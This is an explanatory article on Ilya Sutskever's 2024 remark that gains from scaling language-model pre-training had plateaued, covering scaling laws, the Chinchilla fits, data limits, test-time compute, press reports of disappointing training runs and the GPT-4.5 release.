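# Sutskever's November 2024 remarks to Reuters that gains from scaling pre-training had plateaued

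## What scaling pre-training meant before November 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the news agency Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The word "plateaued" is Hu and Tong's paraphrase in their 11 November story, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), about delays in the race to build larger language models. Pre-training is the first and usually longest phase of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Scaling it up means using a bigger model, more text and more computing power.

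### How pre-training works

Pre-training begins with a collection of documents, much of it from the web, which software cuts into words or fragments of words called tokens. The model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software checks the prediction against the token that actually came next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half scores 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6. The average of these scores is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and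 repeats the process with the next batch of text.

Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, meaning that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so figures from different laboratories are rarely comparable.

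Pre-training produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, including learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score for the result. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, for example on long reasoning.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, reported the best-known early ones. The group trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities when the other two were not limiting it. Each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by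 0.95, and each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, lowered it by about 11 percent. Returns diminished if only the model or only the data grew. The group saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, but noted that loss "must flatten out eventually", since it cannot fall below zero.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave the usual estimate of the compute needed for training. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

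They advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. Large models of the next two years followed this advice, including GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3's loss largely followed the power-law trend, with perhaps a slight deviation. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its developers extrapolated from their models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and found that Gopher performed noticeably worse than predicted on many datasets. They wrote that either Gopher was undertrained or the power law was failing at that size.

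The answer came a few months later from the same company. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size that used the same compute to read more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, which pointed to undertraining as the fault. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the final losses:

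L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss of a model of size N trained on an amount of data D. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for its limited training data. The first penalty shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, so increasing only one variable leaves the other penalty unchanged.

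The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a plot and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the result. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the practical advice robust to several kinds of perturbation. The fitting procedure is still under study, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure's grid of starting values as entirely heuristic.

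### A worked example

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table shows how this loss changes as compute grows. In the rows marked "even split", parameters and tokens grow by the same factor.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
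|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 10×, even split | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 100×, even split | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 1,000×, even split | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 5.9 |
| 10×, larger model only | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited, larger model only | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 6.4 |

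The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, the next by 0.051 and the one after that by 0.036. The law predicts shrinking gains like these from the beginning. Each tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the remaining gap between the loss and E, so the curve seems to level off on an ordinary chart but is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart of that gap. To test whether the law still holds, a researcher therefore has to check whether the improvements are smaller than the formula predicts, not just smaller than last time.

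The corrected constants give the same pattern. Predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.92 at ten times its compute and 1.89 at a hundred times. E also rises to about 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement than in the original fit.

The last two rows of the table concern data. With the text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times the compute gives a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.86 when the model and the data grow together, and no model of any size gets below 1.85. Continued scaling therefore needs ever more text, but the supply of human writing is finite. Sutskever later made this limit central to his explanation. In one projection by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one of ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

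### Three possible meanings of "plateau"

In the strictest sense, a plateau would mean that loss had stopped following the curve, so that a larger run came out worse than smaller runs predicted. Such a result is hard to interpret. Gopher's shortfall looked like a possible end to the trend but turned out to reflect a poor balance between model size and data, and a fault in the training software or a batch of low-quality text could produce the same symptom. The best public evidence before 2024 went against a plateau of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and using it, shortly after the main run began, to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of code outside the training set. OpenAI published no comparable test for anything larger before Sutskever's remark.

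Loss could also follow the curve exactly while the abilities people care about barely improved, because the scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, not success at writing programs or answering exam questions. Small differences in loss have sometimes accompanied large differences in test scores. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics.

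Forecasting particular abilities has proved harder than forecasting loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced the difficulty to the probability that models place on the wrong answers. A model can assign more probability to the right option and still score no better if the probability of one of the listed wrong options also rises. Loss can therefore fall without raising a benchmark score, so a flat score is weak evidence that loss has stopped falling.

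The remaining possibility is that abilities improve, but not by enough to justify the cost. In the worked example, going from one to ten times Chinchilla's compute takes nine additional Chinchilla-sized budgets and lowers the loss by 0.072. The next tenfold increase takes ninety more and lowers it by 0.051, so each unit of compute lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much. Even if the scaling law still held, a company could reasonably stop there if post-training or test-time compute offered larger gains for the same money.

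*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They end up with a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute, so their models can look like evidence of slowing progress when they mainly reflect a decision to reduce running costs.

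People complained about the value of scaling as early as GPT-3's release. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective on gwern.net, the common reaction was disappointment, because GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but its benchmark scores were only moderately higher. Opinion changed once people had used it.

### Sutskever's standing and the expectations after GPT-4

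Sutskever's opinion carried weight because he had been among the first to argue for scale. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), written at Google, used one neural network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second to produce a French translation from it, one word at a time. Ten years later, he returned to the slides from his original talk on that work. They had concluded that with a very large dataset and a very large network, "success is guaranteed". In the transcript in the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he calls this conclusion arguably the start of the scaling hypothesis. He credited his former colleagues Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei with making the approach work in the GPT models.

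Sutskever is listed last among 31 authors on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, whose list of contributions describes him as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models" and credits him with advising several of the researchers. His warning about pre-training was therefore harder to dismiss than one from a long-standing sceptic. But he also had a stake in the matter, because by November 2024 he was running SSI, which he told Hu and Tong was working on an alternative approach.

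The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had set expectations very high. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and GPT-4, in March 2023, scored 86.4. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam around the top tenth of test-takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. That claim was too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of those who sat the July exam, which was still a large improvement over GPT-3.5.

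GPT-4's gains seemed to come mostly from pre-training. OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained version did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exam questions it tested. But the company did not disclose the model's size or the compute, data or methods used to build it, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better techniques. Many people nonetheless expected another large increase in scale to bring a similar jump. That confidence predated GPT-4. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records one participant's remark that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, technology companies told the public that more data and computing power would consistently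 produce better models.

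## What Sutskever told Reuters and how he later explained it

### The wording of the article

Hu and Tong drew on a dozen AI scientists, researchers and investors, and only a few sentences of their story are about Sutskever. They wrote that he had recently told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training "have plateaued". There is little reason to doubt that he described some kind of levelling-off, because news agencies normally attribute a statement to a named person only if that person said something to that effect. But Hu and Tong paraphrased the remark, so it is impossible to tell whether "results" meant loss, measured abilities or value for money.

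The sentences Reuters quoted are vaguer than the claim that gains from scaling pre-training had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," Sutskever said, and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again." These remarks imply that enlarging a known method had been the main source of progress and that new ideas would now matter more. Someone could believe that and still expect larger models to keep improving.

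"Everyone is looking for the next thing" describes what other researchers were doing. They might have been looking because the old method had stopped working or had become too expensive. His last quoted sentence, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", supports more scaling, though it suggests that pre-training in its existing form was no longer the best thing to scale. He did not say in any of these sentences that scaling was over. Only the paraphrased statement that gains had plateaued could be contradicted by measurements, and Hu and Tong printed no loss curve, test score or model name from him to support it.

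Asked what SSI was doing about the problem, Sutskever would say only that it was working on "an alternative approach to scaling up pre-training". That phrase is also the reporters' paraphrase, and it could mean either a replacement for scaling pre-training or a different way to scale it.

It is also unclear how much Sutskever knew firsthand. He had left OpenAI in May 2024, six months before the article appeared, so anything he learned after that about the large laboratories' training runs must have come from other people. Hu and Tong based their account of disappointing runs on three unnamed sources.

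Some commentators took the remarks as proof that "deep learning is hitting a wall", a phrase the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had coined in March 2022. The European think tank CFG objected to this reading in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, pointing out that pre-training is only one part of AI development, so a plateau there would not mean a plateau in AI as a whole.

### Test-time compute and the poker comparison

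Hu and Tong described test-time compute as the alternative. With this approach, a model can produce several possible answers or lines of reasoning, evaluate them and choose the best, instead of immediately settling on one answer. OpenAI had used it in o1, a model released two months earlier, which it made by further training a base model like GPT-4. Five people told the reporters that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were developing their own versions.

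Hu and Tong quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, to show how much the technique could achieve. He told a conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

There are good reasons not to expect the same ratio from language models. A poker program has the exact rules, so it can play out thousands of possible continuations of a hand and count the chips won or lost in each. Extra time gives it more results to compare on a reliable score. A language model writing a legal argument has no such score. It has to judge its own drafts, and if it cannot tell good ones from bad, writing more helps very little. Mathematics and programming are closer to poker because software can often check the answer, and Hu and Tong said the method was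 useful for these kinds of problem.

The ratio also depends on how much the poker program gained from being larger. If size barely improved its play, a modest gain from thinking would equal an enormous increase in size. Language models had gained a great deal from size, so the same gain from thinking would equal a much smaller increase.

Better evidence came from a chart OpenAI had published, in which o1's score on a technical test rose as the model used more computing power on its answers. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, written by a freelance journalist the day after the Reuters story, noted that OpenAI had left the amounts of compute off the axis and that the axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute again. Test-time compute therefore had diminishing returns too. It was also expensive for users. OpenAI charged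 six times as much for the preview version of o1 as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time.

Brown's own argument against relying on pre-training was that further scaling would eventually stop being worth the money. He asked whether anyone would train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that at some point "the scaling paradigm breaks down".

A company can use both methods. A better base model may need less thinking to solve a problem, although a larger one costs more per token. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* suggested that companies might accept smaller gains from conventional scaling and combine both methods to get the best return on their spending.

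Sutskever did not name test-time compute as "the next thing" in any of the quoted remarks. He certainly knew about it, since NVIDIA (2026), in a joint press release with SSI, credited him with heading the research that led to o1. Either he thought the search had to go beyond o1, or he was describing a search to which o1 was already a partial answer.

### SSI's interest in the claim

SSI stood to gain if people believed him. By the time he spoke to Reuters, it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. OpenAI's operating costs for 2024 were nearly $10 billion. SSI had little chance of catching up if success depended mainly on the size of the training run, but a small company led by a famous researcher was a much better investment if new ideas mattered more. The Obsolete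 Newsletter made this point about SSI's funding right after quoting the claim.

Sutskever's financial interest is a reason to want more evidence than his word, but it does not show that he was wrong. According to the same article, almost everyone with up-to-date knowledge of the best models had a large financial interest in a particular view of the models' future. Executives at the bigger companies, which were losing money, needed investors to believe that further spending would pay off. Anyone who dismissed Sutskever because of his financial interest would have to dismiss these executives' assurances too.

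His earlier statements also count slightly in his favour. In April 2023, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist and had no rival company to promote, he told a Stanford audience that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had come from scaling and that things would now "change a little bit". In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a clip from that talk, he explained that large training runs had come to need more time and infrastructure, but he still expected robust progress through improvements in many areas. So he had already begun to play down scale, although what he said then was much milder than "plateaued", and he did not mention a shortage of data.

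### "We have but one internet"

He gave that reason in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, where he said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but that data does not, "because we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that AI had reached "peak data".

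The argument is consistent with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a fixed amount of text limits how low the loss can go. But it concerns the future of pre-training, while the paraphrase in Reuters described something that had already happened. *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, a news article about the talk, reports that he thought existing data could still take AI further.

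In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had tried to estimate when developers would run out of text. In the first version, in 2022, they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They revised this in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as curated collections, and partly because models could be trained on the same text several times without much loss of benefit. They now put the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. From the trends of the time, they projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept training small models on unusually large amounts of text.

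These figures support Sutskever's claim that the limit exists, but they put it later than "peak data" suggests. If parameters and text continued to grow in equal proportion, a model would need 300 trillion tokens only when its training run used about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.74 for such a model, closing four fifths of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and a perfect predictor's. The formula is unlikely to be accurate so far beyond the experiments behind it, and it treats every token as equally useful. Even so, a general shortage of text is a poor explanation for a plateau in November 2024.

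A shortage of high-quality text is a better explanation. Hu and Tong wrote that AI models had exhausted "all the easily accessible data in the world", without giving a source. If they meant the books, reference works and well-written pages that a company can collect cheaply and lawfully, the claim could be true even with hundreds of trillions of lower-quality tokens remaining. A model would then learn less from each additional token than from earlier ones, and the gains from a larger run would fall short of what the formula predicts before the text ran out.

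Sutskever mentioned three things people were trying as successors to pre-training: agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps; synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from; and test-time compute. He called all of them good things to pursue, but said that working out what synthetic data should be was a big challenge. *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* reprints a comment by Shital Shah that explains part of the difficulty. A model that writes text in response to prompts tends to produce variations on what it has already read, which add little new information. Shah proposed letting models use far more compute to produce each piece of text, then training on the results. If this works, the supply of data depends partly on the supply of compute, and Sutskever's contrast between the two becomes less sharp.

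### The interview of November 2025

He gave a fuller account in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November 2025. He dated an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and asked listeners to "add error bars". This contradicts his remark to Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. The later dates fit the history better because GPT-3 and the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues both appeared in 2020. The Reuters remark conveys a change of mood but is not a reliable account of when scaling took over.

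Sutskever told Patel that scaling had attracted companies because they knew that putting more data and compute into the pre-training recipe would produce a better model, whereas money spent on research might produce nothing. He thought this reasoning was weaker by 2025 because the amounts of compute had become so large. He granted that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but when he considered whether it would transform everything, he said, "I don't think that's true". He expected larger models to be noticeably better, which rules out a plateau in the strictest sense, but he doubted that they would improve enough or in the right way.

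He also said that pre-training would run out of data "at some point", a looser timetable than he had given at NeurIPS a year earlier. He allowed that Google's Gemini team might have found a way to get more out of pre-training, but he based this on what people were saying on Twitter, so it is not independent evidence about Gemini.

His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points this out, it fixes the second and brings back the first. Yet such models do very well on hard tests. One explanation he offered was that companies design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours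 and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours.

If he is right about this, more of the same training could keep raising scores without fixing the weakness, so good benchmark results would not fully answer his criticism. He did not propose a measurement that would. He told Patel that he had ideas about what gives humans their advantage but could not discuss them freely, and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

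He did not think that reinforcement learning had simply replaced pre-training as the thing to scale. He had heard, again through Twitter, that companies were now spending more compute on it than on pre-training, but he said he would hardly call this scaling, because the question was whether it was the most productive use of the compute. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that if the rumour is true, further increases will add much more to a company's total compute. A tenfold increase added little when reinforcement learning was a small part of the total, but it multiplies the total by five and a half once the two phases are equal in size.

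One passage in the interview caused confusion. Sutskever predicted that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", which sounds like a forecast that progress would stop. In the next sentence he said that it would continue to improve but would not be "it". He clarified this a few days later in a post on X. According to a 28 November report in The Decoder (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but it was closer to choosing between two things he had already said. The post is his clearest statement of his position, and it is evidence against citing him as having said that scaling no longer works.

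### Nvidia's investment and the missing model

Patel had also asked how SSI could compete. SSI had raised $3 billion, while OpenAI was publicly estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his rivals spent much of their money on running products and on the staff to support them, and divided the rest among many projects. He argued that proving a new idea did not take the largest computers. Researchers had built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two graphics processors, and the experiments behind the transformer, the design used in almost all language models, had needed no more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

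Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, SSI announced a partnership in which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would invest in the company and supply it with new Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia said in its announcement that this would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the same announcement. SSI expected to reach this level within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The announcement did not give the size of the investment, but the Israeli business newspaper Globes put it at about $5 billion (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

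The deal is consistent with what he told Reuters about scaling the right thing. He had never argued that compute was unimportant, and he had told Patel that much more of it helps in building the best possible system. The deal does weaken any interpretation of his remarks that ideas had replaced scale. It is weaker evidence that SSI's method works. Nvidia said it had been given rare access to SSI's closely guarded research before investing, so it presumably found the work promising, but neither company published any results. Nvidia also sells the hardware, and Globes expected SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's processors.

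Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said in August 2026 that the company was about to launch its first model, and Globes reported on 26 August that the launch could come by early the following week. Globes also reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, whereas existing models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. SSI said nothing, and *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, records that no launch followed. As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or research paper in the 29 months since its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch put the chance of any release before the end of the year at 5 percent.

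## The disappointing training runs reported at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Sutskever gave Reuters no measurements, so in November 2024 the evidence for a plateau came mostly from anonymous insiders who described unreleased models to reporters. Three news organisations published such accounts within five days.

### The reports of 9 to 13 November 2024

The Information published the first of these reports on Saturday 9 November. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote that GPT models were improving more slowly, using as their main example Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next large model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. In passages quoted by The Obsolete Newsletter, employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement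 was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee said it was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding.

Early results may have raised hopes too high. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press reports, staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. But loss falls fastest at the start of a run. For a model like Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that the last three quarters of training close only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect predictor that remains after the first quarter.

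The three unnamed sources in Hu and Tong's Reuters story of 11 November described delays and disappointing outcomes at "major AI labs" trying to outperform GPT-4. The story did not tie these problems to a particular model, so they looked widespread, but outsiders had no specific claim to check later.

Rachel Metz and three colleagues at Bloomberg gave the most detail on 13 November, in a story that NDTV republished. Two people told them that Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted and was not as big a step up as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. They said it had done poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on. Three people said an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations. Two people described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said it beat its predecessor on tests, but not by as much as its size and cost warranted.

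These source counts cannot be added together, because the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom. The Orion sources were also judging an unfinished product. OpenAI completed the first round of training in September, the complaint about its coding dated from late summer, and post-training was still under way in November.

### Which causes bear on scaling

Data scarcity is the problem most directly related to scaling, because larger models need more text. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI had tried to fill gaps with synthetic data from GPT-4 and o1, but an employee said this risked making Orion resemble those older models in some ways, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*.

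A Wall Street Journal investigation in December, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, added that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for Orion, each costing about half a billion dollars in computing. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the public internet did not hold enough diverse, high-quality data, so the company hired people to write code and solve mathematical problems while explaining their work. Such writing could fill a gap in coding or mathematics but could not replace the web, because a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, and GPT-4 had trained on an estimated 13 trillion.

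Hu and Tong also mentioned hardware failures and power shortages. These delay a training run and make it more expensive, but they do not change what a model learns from a given amount of text and computing power once the run is complete. They do affect whether a larger run is worth the money, since a machine with more chips breaks down more often. The price of training and running the models also affects this.

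In August 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed a further explanation reported by The Information, that some of OpenAI's changes to pre-training had worked on smaller models but not on larger ones. Developers test new methods on small models because mistakes there waste less compute. If a method saves a tenth of the compute at small scale and nothing at large scale, the large run will fall short of its forecast, even though the older method would still have followed its scaling curve.

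### The replies and the missing experiment

Altman replied, "There is no wall." He did not say whether he meant pre-training or AI progress in general, but his later statements suggest the broader meaning. In a February 2025 blog post, he defended scaling laws in terms of the resources used to "train and run" a model. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *The $19.6 billion pivot* that this wording seems to include test-time compute. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Altman thought scaling laws "absolutely" still held, and the improvements he listed included smarter architectures and better data as well as more computing power.

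Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg but pointed to a podcast with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released two days before the story. Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. He added that Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, which is closer to a denial than anything Altman said. Google DeepMind said it was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". OpenAI declined to comment to either Bloomberg or Reuters, and none of the three companies publicly disputed the details about its own model.

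In December, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He thought it was false overall, since developers could now scale test-time compute too. Clark had reason to play down the problem, so his concession, which concerns measured abilities rather than loss, carries more weight than the companies' general assurances.

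Another objection was that nobody had yet run the experiment that could settle the question. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Larger machines were only just becoming available. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the biggest training systems performed about 7 × 10^18 operations per second in 2022 and 10^20 in 2024, a roughly fourteenfold increase. A hundredfold increase over 2022 would not come until the systems of 2026.

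Orion was therefore one of the first runs well beyond GPT-4. One disappointing run is weak evidence, as Gopher's misleading shortfall had shown, but similar trouble at three companies is harder to blame on one team's mistake. However, the companies drew on much the same web text, so they could have run into the same data shortage, which would not mean that scaling itself had failed. None of them published its forecast alongside its result.

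### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the name differently in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He said that the company chose version numbers by how much compute and efficiency had grown, and that GPT-4.5 was at "that next order of magnitude". By OpenAI's convention, a hundredfold increase raised the version number by one, so a tenfold increase raised it by half. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had hoped that a tenfold increase would feel like a full generation.

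OpenAI did not disclose the compute it used. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.5 × 10^25 operations and GPT-4.5's at ten times that. Part of the tenfold figure may reflect better efficiency rather than more compute, since Chen counted both.

If the estimate is right, the insiders were comparing Orion with jumps it could not have matched. GPT-4 used roughly 80 times the compute of GPT-3, and in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a further tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about a third as much as that 80-fold one. Bloomberg's comparison is fairer, because by OpenAI's convention the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also about tenfold. Even then, the second of two tenfold steps should bring only about 70 percent of the first one's improvement, so a model that improved exactly as the formula predicts would have drawn both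 complaints.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
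| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, most clearly in factual knowledge and mathematics. Its gains in coding were modest, as the leaks had suggested. The far cheaper o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics and software repair, where answers can be checked during reinforcement learning. But it did much worse on factual questions, which depend on what a model learned in pre-training. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the kind of request.

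GPT-4o is a poor baseline for judging how much scale improved GPT-4.5, because it already had better data and post-training than GPT-4. GPT-4.5's gain over the original GPT-4 looks much larger. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives GPT-4 a score of 39 percent on a subset of GPQA, even with a search tool. But comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 overstates the effect of scale, since GPT-4.5 also gained from two years of better methods.

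tmychow tried to separate the two effects with Meta's eight Llama 3 text models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so their methods differed little. Extrapolating from their benchmark scores, he found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. This is the best outside evidence that extra pre-training still improved measured abilities at the expected rate, though GPT-4.5's newer post-training could have hidden a weaker base model.

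GPT-4.5's price was much harder to defend. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, which was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and warned that it might not keep offering it in the API. About six weeks later, the company announced that it would withdraw the model from the API.

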